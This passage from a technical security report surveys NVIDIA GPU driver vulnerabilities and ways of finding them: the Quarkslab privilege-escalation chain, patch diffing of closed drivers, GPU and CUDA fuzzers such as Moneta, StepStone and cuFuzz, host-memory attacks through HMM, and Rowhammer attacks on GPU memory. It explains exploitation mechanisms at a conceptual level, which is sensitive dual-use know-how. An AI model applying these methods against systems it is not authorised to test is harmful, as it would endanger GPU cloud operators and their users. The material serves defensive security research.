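The first bug is in the code that maps memory from the main driver into the shared address range. Most memory objects in the driver hold a pointer to the GPU they belong to, but one type belongs to no GPU, so its pointer is null. The mapping code used this pointer without checking it, and the kernel stopped the thread with an error.

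On its own, the first bug causes a crash. The second bug is that the driver does not clean up after that crash. At the start of many operations, the driver adds a record, stored on the thread's kernel stack, to a global list (technically a tree), and it removes the record at the end. The developers had assumed that every operation would finish. When the first bug stops a thread halfway, Linux frees the stack but the list still points to it, so the driver later uses memory that may hold something else.

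Quarkslab combined the two bugs into a program that gave an ordinary user full administrative rights. The demonstration ran on a laptop and used buffers from the webcam driver to control what filled the freed memory. The program would probably fail on a machine under constant heavy load, and it leaves most of the NVIDIA driver unusable, so an AI server is a harder target for it than the laptop was. But the bugs were in a driver package for servers, and another attacker might find a different way to fill the memory.

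NVIDIA's October 2025 update fixed the first bug by skipping operations that need a GPU when the memory has none. For the second, NVIDIA wrote a new function that keeps the record on the heap, where it remains after the thread ends. Quarkslab read the new source and found that NVIDIA seemed to use this function in only one place. Other parts of the driver still put the record on the stack and could have the same problem if a different bug stopped a thread there. Quarkslab had not tested this, and the bulletin gave customers no reason to suspect it.

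Quarkslab and NVIDIA give different identifiers for the first bug. Quarkslab's article lists it as CVE-2025-23300, while NVIDIA credits Quarkslab's Robin Bastide with CVE-2025-23330. Both list the second bug as CVE-2025-23280, and a notice by the UAE Cyber Security Council gives it a score of 7.0.

The same October update fixed two bugs that Sam Lovejoy and Valentina Palmiotti of IBM had reported. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025) classes one as a double free, in which the driver releases the same piece of memory twice. It attributes the bug to a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations overlap. The other bug is a failure to check for an empty pointer, which Wiz's *CVE-2025-23332* scores at 5.0 because it can only crash the system. According to a conference summary, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025), in *CUDA de Grâce*, used a double free of this kind to escape a container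 on a live Azure AI service and take over the host.

That result matters for how operators read severity scores. CVE-2025-23282 scores 7.0, well below the toolkit flaws, even though a driver flaw of this type had the same outcome in the Azure case. An attack counts as local in CVSS if the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, and the ratings for CVE-2025-23332 include that condition. The condition is a real obstacle on a personal computer, but anyone who can pay for an account on a GPU cloud meets it there.

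### Comparing two builds of a closed driver

NVIDIA's driver for Windows has no published source, so an auditor has only the compiled file to study. Patch diffing compares versions from before and after a security fix, which must change some of the code. LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA’s CVE-2026-24190* used this method to compare build 596.21, compiled on 16 April 2026, with build 596.36, which contained the May security fixes.

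A byte-by-byte comparison would have been nearly useless, because a function's bytes can change while its behaviour stays the same. One added line of source can move everything after it to new addresses, and the compiler may choose different registers. LevelBlue, a security services company, reduced this noise by choosing two builds from the same branch released within days of each other, which left little time for new features. It then ran BinDiff, which pairs the functions of two programs by their structure, such as their blocks of code and the jumps between them, and gives each pair a similarity score. The analyst can set aside the pairs that match and read the others in Ghidra, which turns machine code back into approximate C.

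LevelBlue isolated 35 functions in this way and judged that 19 of them contained security fixes. The similarity score was no guide to importance. One function was 98.7% the same in both builds, and LevelBlue treated the remaining difference as one of the most serious fixes in the update. It attributed these changes to three CVEs:

| Change in the newer build | What LevelBlue inferred about the older one | CVE that LevelBlue assigned |
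|---|---|---|
| A size limit drops from 864 to 848 bytes | The driver could write past the end of a structure | CVE-2026-24193 |
| An error path now releases a lock | Repeated bad requests could block other threads permanently | CVE-2026-24182 |
| Fourteen ioctl handlers check for a fixed number before reading a request | The handlers processed requests without validating them | CVE-2026-24190 |
| One kind of request gets its own place to store a pointer | Different requests could overwrite the same pointer | CVE-2026-24190 |
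| A handler checks that an object is ready and that nothing is freeing it | The driver could use an unfinished or discarded object | CVE-2026-24190 |

The first two inferences agree with the public descriptions. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also describes CVE-2026-24193 as an out-of-bounds write. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24182 as a leak of driver locks.

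The match for CVE-2026-24190 is weaker. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's description of improper access to GPU resources and classes the flaw as missing authorisation, meaning that the driver carried out a request without checking that the user had the right to make it. The change to the fourteen handlers could conceivably be a repair of that kind. A shared place for pointers and a half-finished object are different mistakes, and those fixes may belong to other CVEs in the same update. The compiled driver contains no CVE numbers, so the comparison alone cannot show which fix belongs to which flaw.

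LevelBlue's claim that the fixed number authenticates requests to the fourteen handlers is also open to doubt. The number is written into the driver, where anyone with a disassembler can find it, and any program can put it in a request. Checking for it can catch requests in the wrong format, but it cannot show who sent a request or what that user is allowed to do.

LevelBlue read the code and does not describe triggering any of the flaws. It examined only a selection of 35 functions, so 19 is better understood as a minimum for the update. The other 16 may be ordinary changes, or fixes the analyst did not recognise.

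Other people had found these flaws. NVIDIA credits CVE-2026-24190 to Sihyun Roh and Byoungyoung Lee of Seoul National University, and CVE-2026-24182 to the security company Binarly. Once a patch is released, an auditor can use patch diffing to learn what the mistake was, check whether the repair is complete, and search the unchanged functions for similar mistakes. An attacker can use it to target machines whose owners have yet to install the update.

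### The manager between virtual machines

A customer who exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's own GPU driver gains control only of that guest. The virtual GPU manager on the host, however, takes requests from every guest that shares the card. Slides for the Black Hat talk *Another Road Leads To The Host* (2021) describe NVIDIA's manager as a background program that starts when a guest with a virtual GPU starts, loads a plugin and communicates with the host's driver. The manager does not run if the operator gives a guest an entire physical GPU, so its flaws do not matter in that case.

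The manager and its plugin were closed source, as was the core of the kernel driver at the time. NVIDIA's 2022 source release covered the kernel modules but not the manager, a separate program that outsiders still have to study as machine code or through its behaviour.

In August 2025, GCVE (2025) listed CVE-2025-23284, which could let a malicious guest overflow a buffer on the stack of Nvidia's virtual GPU manager. CVE-2025-23352, found by Giovanni Di Santi, Andrea Di Dio and Cristiano Giuffrida of VU Amsterdam, followed in October. It could let a guest make the manager use an uninitialized pointer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23352* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.8 and warns that an attacker might run code. According to heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, the corrected releases of the virtual GPU software were 16.12, 18.5 and 19.2.

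In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed several more vulnerabilities, including CVE-2026-24200, a use of stack memory after the manager had released it. CVE-2026-47574, which scores 9.9, followed in September. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a report by a Japanese news site, highlighted the critical rating in the virtual GPU software, although the rest of the bulletin dealt mainly with the display driver.

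Like AMD's notices, these give an operator enough information to decide whether to update. An auditor searching for variants of a flaw would first have to find the faulty code by comparing builds, as LevelBlue did, and would have no source code to confirm the result.

Scores for the manager are also hard to compare with those for the toolkit. CVSS rates a flaw higher if it lets an attacker affect something beyond the component that contains it. The ratings for CVE-2024-0132 include that effect. The rating in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* does not, although an attacker who took over the manager would be running code on the host. Part of the difference between two scores may therefore come from where the assessor drew the component's boundary.

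Tenable's scanner, Nessus, checks for the May 2026 flaws by comparing the version number that the manager reports with the list, without testing for the flaws themselves. A clean result shows that the operator has installed the update but not that the update works, and the toolkit's first repair did not fully work.

### What publishing the driver's source changed

Outsiders have been able to read the source of NVIDIA's kernel driver since 2022, which made it easier to audit but not necessarily safer. Quarkslab built its calls from the published headers, traced a crash to the line that caused it, and could see that NVIDIA had applied the second repair in only one place. LevelBlue, working on the closed Windows driver, had to guess what unnamed functions did and could not be sure which flaw a change fixed.

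However, outsiders had found flaws without source code before. The 2021 Black Hat talk described a route from a guest's message to an escape from the virtual machine, through software that was almost entirely closed source. Publishing source code also does not prevent flaws. The Container Toolkit was open source when Wiz audited it, and it still had critical flaws in two successive years and another serious one in 2026.

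Counting reported flaws would not show whether open code is safer either, because the count rises with the number of people looking, and GPUs have become far more attractive targets since 2022. A fair test would compare how many flaws remain in similar open and closed code after a similar amount of searching, which none of these audits measured. The evidence supports the narrower claim that publishing the kernel modules' code made it easier for outsiders to find flaws in them and check the repairs.

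Some of that benefit may extend to the closed Windows driver. NVIDIA lists CVE-2026-24190 and CVE-2026-24193 for both Windows and Linux, which suggests that the two drivers share code, so a reader of the Linux source may find mistakes that also affect Windows. Such a review can't cover the GPU's firmware, CUDA's user-mode driver or the virtual GPU manager. A provider who follows Wiz's advice and moves customers from containers to virtual machines on shared cards therefore replaces a toolkit that anyone can read with a manager that few people outside NVIDIA have examined.

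## Fuzzing GPU drivers and CUDA libraries

Fuzzing automates the kind of driver testing that Quarkslab did by hand. A program called a fuzzer runs the target on generated inputs and checks for crashes or other faults. It can try millions of inputs a day, including many that no developer or reviewer would think of.

Continuous fuzzing has led to thousands of bug reports for the Linux kernel, mostly in common parts such as networking and file systems. GPU drivers have been fuzzed less because they are harder to fuzz, and code that runs on the GPU itself has been fuzzed even less.

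### How coverage guides the search

Purely random inputs tend to fail a program's first checks, so they test the same few lines repeatedly. Most modern fuzzers therefore measure coverage, the share of a program's code that a test has executed. They do this by counting basic blocks (runs of instructions without a jump) or edges (jumps from one block to another).

AFL++ is a widely used open-source fuzzer for ordinary programs. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds, and a harness, which is a program that passes each input to the code under test. AFL++ repeatedly picks an input and mutates it, for example by flipping bits or merging it with another input. It then runs the harness and records which edges the new input used and roughly how often. It keeps inputs that use a new edge so it can mutate them later, saves those that crash the program, and discards the rest. Each input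 it keeps reaches code that earlier ones did not, so the fuzzer gradually gets past checks that a random input would almost never pass.

The loop can report only the faults it detects. A program that reads one byte beyond a buffer usually gets whatever data is stored there and keeps running. Testers therefore add sanitizers, tools that check memory accesses while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each buffer with a guard zone and stops the program if it accesses that zone. The Linux kernel has its own version.

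### Why GPU drivers are hard to fuzz

The effect of a driver call depends on the calls before it. A program must open the device file before it can send an ioctl, and many NVIDIA ioctls must include handles, which are numbers the driver assigned to objects it created earlier. If a handle is wrong, the driver returns an error after running very little code.

Suppose a flaw appears only after one exact sequence of five calls, and a fuzzer draws each call at random from 50. The chance that a test contains the right sequence is 1 in 50⁵, or 1 in 312.5 million. At 35,000 tests a minute, a good speed for a GPU driver on a large server, finding the flaw would take about six days on average. If each correct call runs new code, a fuzzer that tracks coverage can find the calls one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 250 in total. This does not work when the first four calls run only code the fuzzer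 has already covered. These estimates also ignore the calls' arguments, and a single handle is a 32-bit number with 4.3 billion possible values.

Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, relies on descriptions of the calls to avoid much of this guessing. They list each call's arguments and permitted values, and which calls produce values that others need. People wrote most of syzkaller's built-in descriptions by hand. Doing so is impractical for NVIDIA's driver, which has about a million lines of code and receives most of its requests through ioctls in NVIDIA's own formats.

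The GPU interrupts the driver when work finishes, so the same calls can leave the driver in a different state if an interrupt arrives slightly earlier or later. The driver also reads the card's registers as it works, and NVIDIA's driver stops if it finds no GPU. Each test therefore normally needs a physical GPU. A large server can run 128 tests in parallel on its processors, but it may have only eight GPUs.

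### Starting from a driver already in use

*Moneta* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by starting each test from a driver that a real program has already set up. It first runs the driver and ordinary graphics and computing programs in a virtual machine with direct control of a physical GPU. Every so many ioctls, it saves a complete snapshot of the virtual machine's memory and processor state. It also records the system calls that follow each snapshot and the GPU's responses to the driver.

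The fuzzing takes place later, on servers without a GPU. Moneta loads a snapshot and puts an emulated GPU at the same address on the bus, without the driver detecting the change. The emulated GPU responds according to rules derived from the recorded responses. The fuzzer replaces the original program and inherits its open connections to the driver, so the program's handles remain valid. It replays some of the recorded calls, adds mutated ones, checks for faults, then restores the virtual machine and starts again.

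Replaying recorded calls from the beginning, without a snapshot, does not reliably recreate a driver's state, because handles and memory addresses change between runs and the replay soon diverges from the original. Moneta recorded 200 calls after each snapshot, and fewer than a dozen of them added coverage before the driver's behaviour diverged. A snapshot restores the state exactly, but only as it was when saved, and the recordings let the fuzzer reach some of the states between snapshots.

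Jung and colleagues fuzzed the drivers for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD Radeon GPUs and Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. They ran 128 copies of the fuzzer in parallel for 24 hours per driver and repeated each experiment three times. They also tested two reduced versions of Moneta. The first used only one early snapshot, taken just after the driver had started, and the second also left out the recorded system calls. All three versions used the same hand-written ioctl descriptions and the same emulated GPU. The last three columns give the average number of basic blocks reached.

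| Driver | Lines of code | Full Moneta | Without later snapshots | Without later snapshots or recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 925,157 | 17,115 | 7,591 | 7,198 |
| AMD Radeon | 225,341 | 3,879 | 3,613 | 3,259 |
| Arm Mali | 83,260 | 1,748 | 1,518 | 1,363 |

The snapshots more than doubled the coverage of NVIDIA's driver but added only 7% for AMD and 15% for Mali. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from NVIDIA's driver, the largest of the three. The figures are counts of blocks, so they do not show what share of each driver the fuzzer missed.

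Moneta found ten bugs that were unknown when the campaigns began: five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Mali's. Other people found one of the AMD bugs at about the same time. The vendors confirmed all ten and assigned five CVEs. Because an emulated GPU could in theory make a driver fail in ways that real hardware never would, the team ran a short program for each bug on a machine with a real GPU, and all ten bugs appeared there too.

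Four of the NVIDIA bugs appeared only with the later snapshots. Two were out-of-bounds writes with the same cause. The driver calculated a buffer's size from a number in the request without checking for integer overflow, so a very large number could produce a buffer that was too small, and the driver then wrote past its end. The request also had to contain three valid handles. Each bug took a single further ioctl to trigger, one from a snapshot taken after 339 system calls and the other from a snapshot taken after 9,441.

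Moneta's results depend on the programs that run while it takes its snapshots. Jung and colleagues used a web page showing an aquarium and a fractal generator written with OpenCL, a general alternative to CUDA. One of the two out-of-bounds writes was in graphics code, and the ioctl that triggered it appeared hundreds of times in the graphics recordings but at most once in the computing ones. The team argues that most computing programs use similar parts of the driver. But a server that spreads a language model over several GPUs probably creates driver states that a fractal generator does not, and Moneta would start from those states only if someone took snapshots of such a server.

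The method also needs the driver's source code, because the team compiled coverage tracking and sanitizers into it. The campaign therefore tested version 530.41.03 of NVIDIA's open kernel modules. A snapshot works only with the build it came from, so testers need new snapshots for each release, but they can reuse the recorded calls if the interface has not changed.

### Reaching the driver through its libraries

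Moneta still relied on ioctl descriptions that its developers wrote by hand. *StepStone* (Zou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found only 31 specialised calls and one data structure in those descriptions for the NVIDIA and AMD drivers together. It proposed fuzzing the libraries above the driver instead. CUDA has more than 400 documented functions, which send the driver correctly formed ioctls, so a fuzzer that calls them can test the driver without knowing the driver's private formats. The fuzzer still needs a description of each function, which StepStone uses language models to write from the manuals.

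In the first attempt, the team gave OpenAI's o1-preview the documentation for 20 CUDA functions and 20 functions from Vulkan, a graphics library. The descriptions it wrote were unusable because they omitted some functions and parts of data structures, missed dependencies between functions and contained many syntax errors.

StepStone therefore splits the work, handling one function at a time and adding each result to a table. A conventional parser takes the data types from NVIDIA's header files. One model searches the manual for the permitted values of each option, and another searches it for cases in which one function needs the output of another. The main model then fills in a structured form, and ordinary code converts the form to syzkaller's language. The manual can permit far fewer values than the header file does. For example, one CUDA function has an option that the header file declares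 as a 32-bit integer, which allows 4.3 billion values, but the manual allows only two.

The descriptions for four libraries cost about 1,200 dollars and took two to seven hours per library. They contained roughly one error for every ten functions, and a person could usually fix each error in seconds or minutes. In a 24-hour test on NVIDIA's driver, using CUDA alone, fuzzing with descriptions produced without either of the two searches reached slightly more than 15,000 basic blocks. Fuzzing with descriptions produced with both searches passed that figure within about an hour and finished at about 25,000.

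In a 24-hour comparison, StepStone covered about four times as much of NVIDIA's driver as earlier tools did, and about twice as much of AMD's and Mali's. The earlier tools were SyzDescribe, which analyses a driver's source code by fixed rules, KernelGPT, which gives the source to a language model, and Moneta. Not all of them were strong baselines. SyzDescribe was missing from the AMD comparison because it could not produce descriptions for that driver, and KernelGPT was missing from the NVIDIA comparison because its descriptions lacked more than 60 data structures and would not compile.

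Zou and colleagues also used only Moneta's descriptions, without its snapshots and recordings, because they wanted to compare descriptions. In Moneta's own experiments, the snapshots more than doubled the coverage of NVIDIA's driver, so a fourfold lead over the descriptions alone overstates the lead over the complete tool. StepStone's descriptions could also guide tests that start from Moneta's snapshots.

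StepStone needs physical GPUs, so the team used a server with eight NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada cards, a desktop with one AMD card, and Pixel 6 phones with Mali GPUs. In week-long campaigns on all three, StepStone found 11 previously unknown bugs, all in NVIDIA's driver (version 560.35.03). This does not show that AMD's and Arm's drivers are safer, because NVIDIA's driver is about five times the size of AMD's and received far more test runs, as the NVIDIA server had more hardware.

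The 11 bugs also vary in severity. Four are use-after-free bugs in the driver, and one is an out-of-bounds read. Three are warnings, in which the kernel or the driver detected an inconsistency without any sign of memory corruption. Zou and colleagues list seven of the bugs as found through CUDA and four through Vulkan, but elsewhere in the paper they give the counts as eight and three.

One of the use-after-free bugs occurred when a program asked the driver to map device memory into the program's address space. The driver had already freed its record of the allocation but still read a physical memory address from it. An attacker who controlled what replaced the freed record might gain access to any part of the machine's memory. SyzDescribe could not have found this bug because it generates only ioctls and calls that open a device, and the faulty code handled a memory-mapping request. StepStone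 reached it because some CUDA functions make such requests. NVIDIA was still working on the team's reports when the paper went to press.

The libraries also limit what StepStone can test, because they may reject a bad argument before it reaches the driver. An attacker can skip the libraries and send the driver a malformed ioctl directly, as Quarkslab did. Zou and colleagues could not tell how many checks the libraries make, because the libraries are closed source and NVIDIA's licence prohibits reverse engineering. CUDA might never send requests with the overflowing sizes that Moneta found. The team therefore presents StepStone as an addition to direct fuzzing of the driver, not a replacement for it.

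### Testing the code that runs on the GPU

CUDA programs combine ordinary CPU code with functions that thousands of threads run at once on the GPU. Programmers write both in a form of C++, with the same risk of memory errors. These errors are harder to notice on a GPU, which often continues after a bad access or reports it late. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can detect out-of-bounds accesses, reads of uninitialized memory, and data races, in which threads use the same memory without proper coordination.

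*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes NVIDIA's cuFuzz, which runs complete CUDA programs on a real GPU. It extends AFL++ with a tool that modifies GPU code as it loads, so the fuzzer's coverage also includes the branches the GPU took. This works without source code. Compute Sanitizer cannot run in the same process as the coverage tool, so cuFuzz runs it in a separate process, and only on inputs that reached new coverage.

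Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tested 14 programs, nine of them open source and five built around NVIDIA's closed libraries. They found 43 previously unknown bugs, and developers had fixed 40 of them by publication. Of the 43 bugs, 19 were in the closed libraries, with five in nvTIFF, two in nvJPEG, nine in nvJPEG2000 and three in cuDNN, a library for neural networks. The first three libraries process image files, which a service may well accept from untrusted users. Six of the bugs in these three were writes outside a buffer in GPU memory. The paper does not examine whether an attacker could exploit any of the bugs.

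Tracking coverage on the GPU helped cuFuzz mainly with the closed-source libraries, where it increased the number of GPU code edges reached by 9% to 289%. It brought no such gain on the open-source programs, where CPU coverage was enough to guide the fuzzer and plain AFL++ ran faster.

cuFuzz runs typical programs at most tens of times a second on one GPU because every new process has to start CUDA. Tracking GPU coverage cuts the speed by 67% for inputs that reach the GPU, and the check for data races cuts it by 66%. Average speeds can also be misleading. One image program averaged 46 inputs a second, but most of those were damaged files that the CPU code rejected at once, and inputs that reached the GPU ran at 1.2 a second.

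Testing complete programs avoids false alarms. Earlier GPU fuzzers called each GPU function on its own with arbitrary arguments, including combinations the surrounding program would never allow. When the two researchers tried this method on the nine open-source programs, it reported 16 errors that could not occur in the real programs and found only 6 of the 14 real bugs in the GPU code. cuFuzz found all 14, with no false alarms. One bug the earlier method missed was in an image program that did not check whether its request for GPU memory had succeeded. With a large enough image, the request failed and the GPU function read from an invalid address. A harness that tests the GPU function alone sets up the memory correctly, so the bug never appears.

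The other tool, *CuFuzz*, from Georgia Tech and Intel, translates GPU code into CPU code and then uses AFL++ and AddressSanitizer unchanged. It turns each group of GPU threads into a loop and GPU memory into ordinary memory, so AddressSanitizer can catch overflows that would occur on the GPU. Testers need no GPU, but they need the source code, so they cannot use this method on closed-source libraries such as cuDNN and nvJPEG.

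A straightforward translation would be very slow, since one CPU would have to do the work of thousands of threads. CuFuzz reduces this work in two ways. In many GPU functions, the address a thread uses rises or falls steadily with the thread's number. If any thread in such a function goes outside the buffer, the first or last one does too, so CuFuzz starts with the groups of threads at both ends and often needs no others. This made the test programs 32 times as fast on average. CuFuzz also deletes calculations that cannot affect which addresses the program uses, which increased speed by another 33%. The program then gives wrong answers, but it makes the same memory accesses.

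Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis object that translated code often runs less than once a second for complex functions. *CuFuzz* reports speeds that low for two of its 14 test programs and about 80 runs a second for the fastest, all on an ordinary desktop processor. These speeds overlap with those of cuFuzz, although the two teams used mostly different programs and different hardware. The two approaches differ more clearly on data races, because a translated program runs the threads of a group in a fixed order, which hides errors that depend on how threads overlap on a real GPU.

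*CuFuzz* reports 122 security vulnerabilities in 14 benchmark programs, made up of 15 crashes in GPU code, 40 crashes in CPU code and 67 hangs, which are runs that took longer than ten seconds. In seven of the programs, some crashes came from a fault in CuFuzz itself, which divided by zero when an input specified no work. Others were unhandled errors from a program's argument parser. The 122 findings are therefore not comparable with the 43 bugs that cuFuzz found, nearly all of which developers had fixed.

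### From a GPU memory error to the host process

For a long time, a memory error in GPU code mostly threatened data on the GPU, because CUDA programs either copied data to and from the GPU or set aside specific memory for the CPU and GPU to share. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a newer feature of Linux and NVIDIA's driver, saves programmers work by letting GPU code read and write all the ordinary memory of the program that launched it. NVIDIA's open driver has enabled HMM by default since version 535, when used with CUDA 12.2 or later and a recent Linux kernel, so it also affects programs whose developers never planned to use it.

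In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University demonstrated an attack called GHOST-ATTACK on PyTorch and on the part of the Chrome browser that handles the GPU. The attacker either exploits a memory-safety error in a program's GPU code through crafted input, or gets the program to run GPU code that the attacker wrote, as a browser may do for a web page. The attacker can then alter the host program's memory and change what its CPU code does.

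Address randomization did not prevent this, just as it did not protect vLLM from its video flaw. CUDA's runtime always placed one of its regions at the same address, and data reachable from there revealed where everything else was. The runtime's developers seem to have assumed that GPU code could not read the host's memory, which was true of most programs before HMM.

The attacker gains the host process's privileges and would need another flaw, such as one in the kernel driver, to control the whole machine. But on a model server, the host process already holds the weights and the users' conversations. A customer who rents a GPU to run their own code gains little from the attack because they already control that process. The danger is greatest for services that run GPU code on other people's files. HMM is therefore a reason to take the six out-of-bounds writes in NVIDIA's image libraries seriously,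 although nobody has shown that they would work in such an attack.

Roh and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 2 June 2025, along with a prototype defence called SHELL. A modified compiler identifies which memory the program is meant to share with the GPU, and a modified driver blocks GPU access to the rest. In their tests, SHELL stopped every variant of the attack with negligible loss of speed. Operators would have to rebuild their software and change the driver to use it.

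### What a campaign without crashes establishes

If a fuzzing campaign ends without a crash, the tester knows that, in the version and configuration tested, none of the inputs tried caused a fault that the chosen detectors could catch. This is useful, particularly when the campaign ran for a long time and reached most of the code, but it does not prove that the software has no memory errors.

Moneta ran about 51 million tests on NVIDIA's driver in 24 hours. If each test had been a random sequence of five calls, each chosen from 50 options, the campaign would still have had an 85% chance of missing one particular sequence. An attacker who has read the source code can send that sequence on the first try.

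Code can have high coverage and still contain bugs. A division fails only when the divisor is zero, and a test can run that line a million times without trying zero. The number of bugs found also depends on the detectors. With its sanitizers switched off, cuFuzz reached nearly the same coverage but found 9 bugs instead of 36. Plain AFL++ found 11. In cuDNN, the full version of cuFuzz found three bugs, while plain AFL++ and cuFuzz with sanitizers off found none.

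Sanitizers miss errors too. *CuFuzz* describes a set of 100 small GPU programs, each with a deliberate memory error. Without a sanitizer, the GPU reported 8 of the errors. Compute Sanitizer caught 36, and AddressSanitizer caught 48 after translation to CPU code. Both sanitizers rely largely on guard zones around buffers, so they can miss an access that jumps over the zone and lands in another valid buffer. The researchers chose the mix of errors, so these figures do not show what share of real bugs each tool would miss.

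Some serious flaws, such as the missing ownership check that Wiz found in Triton, do not involve a memory error. A fuzzer would have recorded Wiz's requests as successful. It could find such a flaw only if the tester had specified what each user may access and added a check that reported violations. Fuzzers can also miss races that depend on exact timing. cuFuzz treats two runs as the same if they follow the same branches, even when the threads overlapped differently, so its coverage feedback does not guide it toward new timings.

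Fuzzing results also depend on the harness and the length of the campaign. cuFuzz found nothing in cuBLAS, the library that does much of the arithmetic in AI models, but its harness tested only matrix multiplication and each input was just four integers, so most of the library's functions never ran. StepStone's coverage of NVIDIA's driver rose by about 3,000 blocks in the 14th hour of a 24-hour run, so a tester who stopped after 12 hours would not have known that this code was reachable.

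Neither driver fuzzer tested the GPU's firmware properly. Moneta's tests run without a GPU, so the firmware does not run, and Jung and colleagues limited their search to flaws that do not require compromised firmware. StepStone uses real GPUs, whose GSP firmware processes the driver's requests. But the team could compile coverage tracking and sanitizers only into the kernel driver, so a memory error in the firmware would go unnoticed unless it also made the driver fail.

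## Memory errors and drivers that trust the GPU

Code audits usually assume that memory keeps what a program wrote to it and that the device the driver controls behaves as its maker intended. Even if a reviewer finds that the kernel driver builds its page tables correctly, the tables prevent processes from reading each other's memory only while they stay as the driver wrote them. Moneta's emulated GPU imitated a real card, so the campaign tested the driver against hostile programs but not a hostile GPU.

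Rowhammer undermines both assumptions. DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. The memory refreshes every row many times a second, which normally restores the charge, but a program that opens one row fast enough flips nearby bits before the refresh. Researchers have known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Graphics memory seemed harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes more often, so a program can open a row fewer times between refreshes.

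A group at the University of Toronto has published three Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, each starting from a program with ordinary rights that can run CUDA code. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) damaged a model's weights. GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues), the page-table attack described earlier, took over the host. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also took over the host, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on, which stores extra check bits with the data so that the GPU can repair small errors.

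| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | ECC during the tests | Reported to NVIDIA | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | 15 January 2025 | July 2025 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off on all four, then on for the A6000 | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 |

### GPUHammer and a model's weights

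GPUHammer tested three cards, spending 30 hours on each of four memory banks (separately addressed blocks of rows) per card. Eight bits flipped on the RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory, with at least one in each bank tested. None flipped on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card. The A6000's memory tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours to prevent flips, but it appears to track only 16 rows per bank, so the attack repeatedly accessed more rows than that.

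One flipped bit can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-classification models while the attacker and the victim shared the GPU by time-slicing. Every model's accuracy fell below 0.5%, in one case from 80%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight at the vulnerable memory location. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough on average. Two other flips landed in less significant bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

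On 9 July 2025, NVIDIA published a security notice advising customers to switch on ECC across several generations of workstation and data-centre cards, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. Some newer cards also correct errors inside the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that this feature works automatically. The advice fitted the evidence at the time, because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC repairs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA also said the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings. Most owners therefore could not tell how exposed they were.

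### GPUBreach and the driver's buffers

GPU page tables are in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can change them. On an A6000, Lin and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks, nine of them in positions where they could redirect a page-table entry in a way useful to an attacker. Finding each usable flip took about three hours. Once one was found, an ordinary CUDA program needed 17 seconds on average to gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

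A page-table entry can also refer to the host's memory. Servers can limit this with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of host memory a device may reach. Two other teams altered GPU page tables at about the same time, in attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. They could take over the host only with the IOMMU off. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it is off by default in BIOS settings.

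GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The GPU and the driver exchange messages through buffers in host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The IOMMU checks where a write goes, but not what it contains. The researchers explained in The Hacker News (2026) that the compromised GPU wrote only to the driver's own buffers, and the attack then relied on bugs in the driver.

Normally only the GSP and the GPU's memory-management unit write to these buffers, and NVIDIA's developers had trusted their contents. Lin and colleagues read the driver's source and found dozens of places where it used values from them without checking, for example as the size of a copy or a position in an array. In the case they demonstrated, the driver copied a message from the GSP into a temporary buffer with room for 16 elements. It took the number of elements from the message, so a number above 16 made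 the driver write past the end of the buffer and over data that controlled its later writes, which made it possible to attack the host.

The source code could also mislead a reviewer. The driver reads more than a dozen values from another buffer, where the GPU reports memory faults. Some of these reads have an assertion beside them, which stops the program if a value is out of range. But the compiler includes these assertions only in debug builds, not in the driver that customers install.

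### GPUThor and error correction

Both earlier attacks fail when ECC is on. NVIDIA does not publish its ECC method, so GPUThor infers it from deliberately caused errors. Each 16-byte block of data appears to have its own check byte, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware mistakenly flips a fourth bit and passes on the wrong data. ECC is therefore reliable only if three flips almost never occur in the same block.

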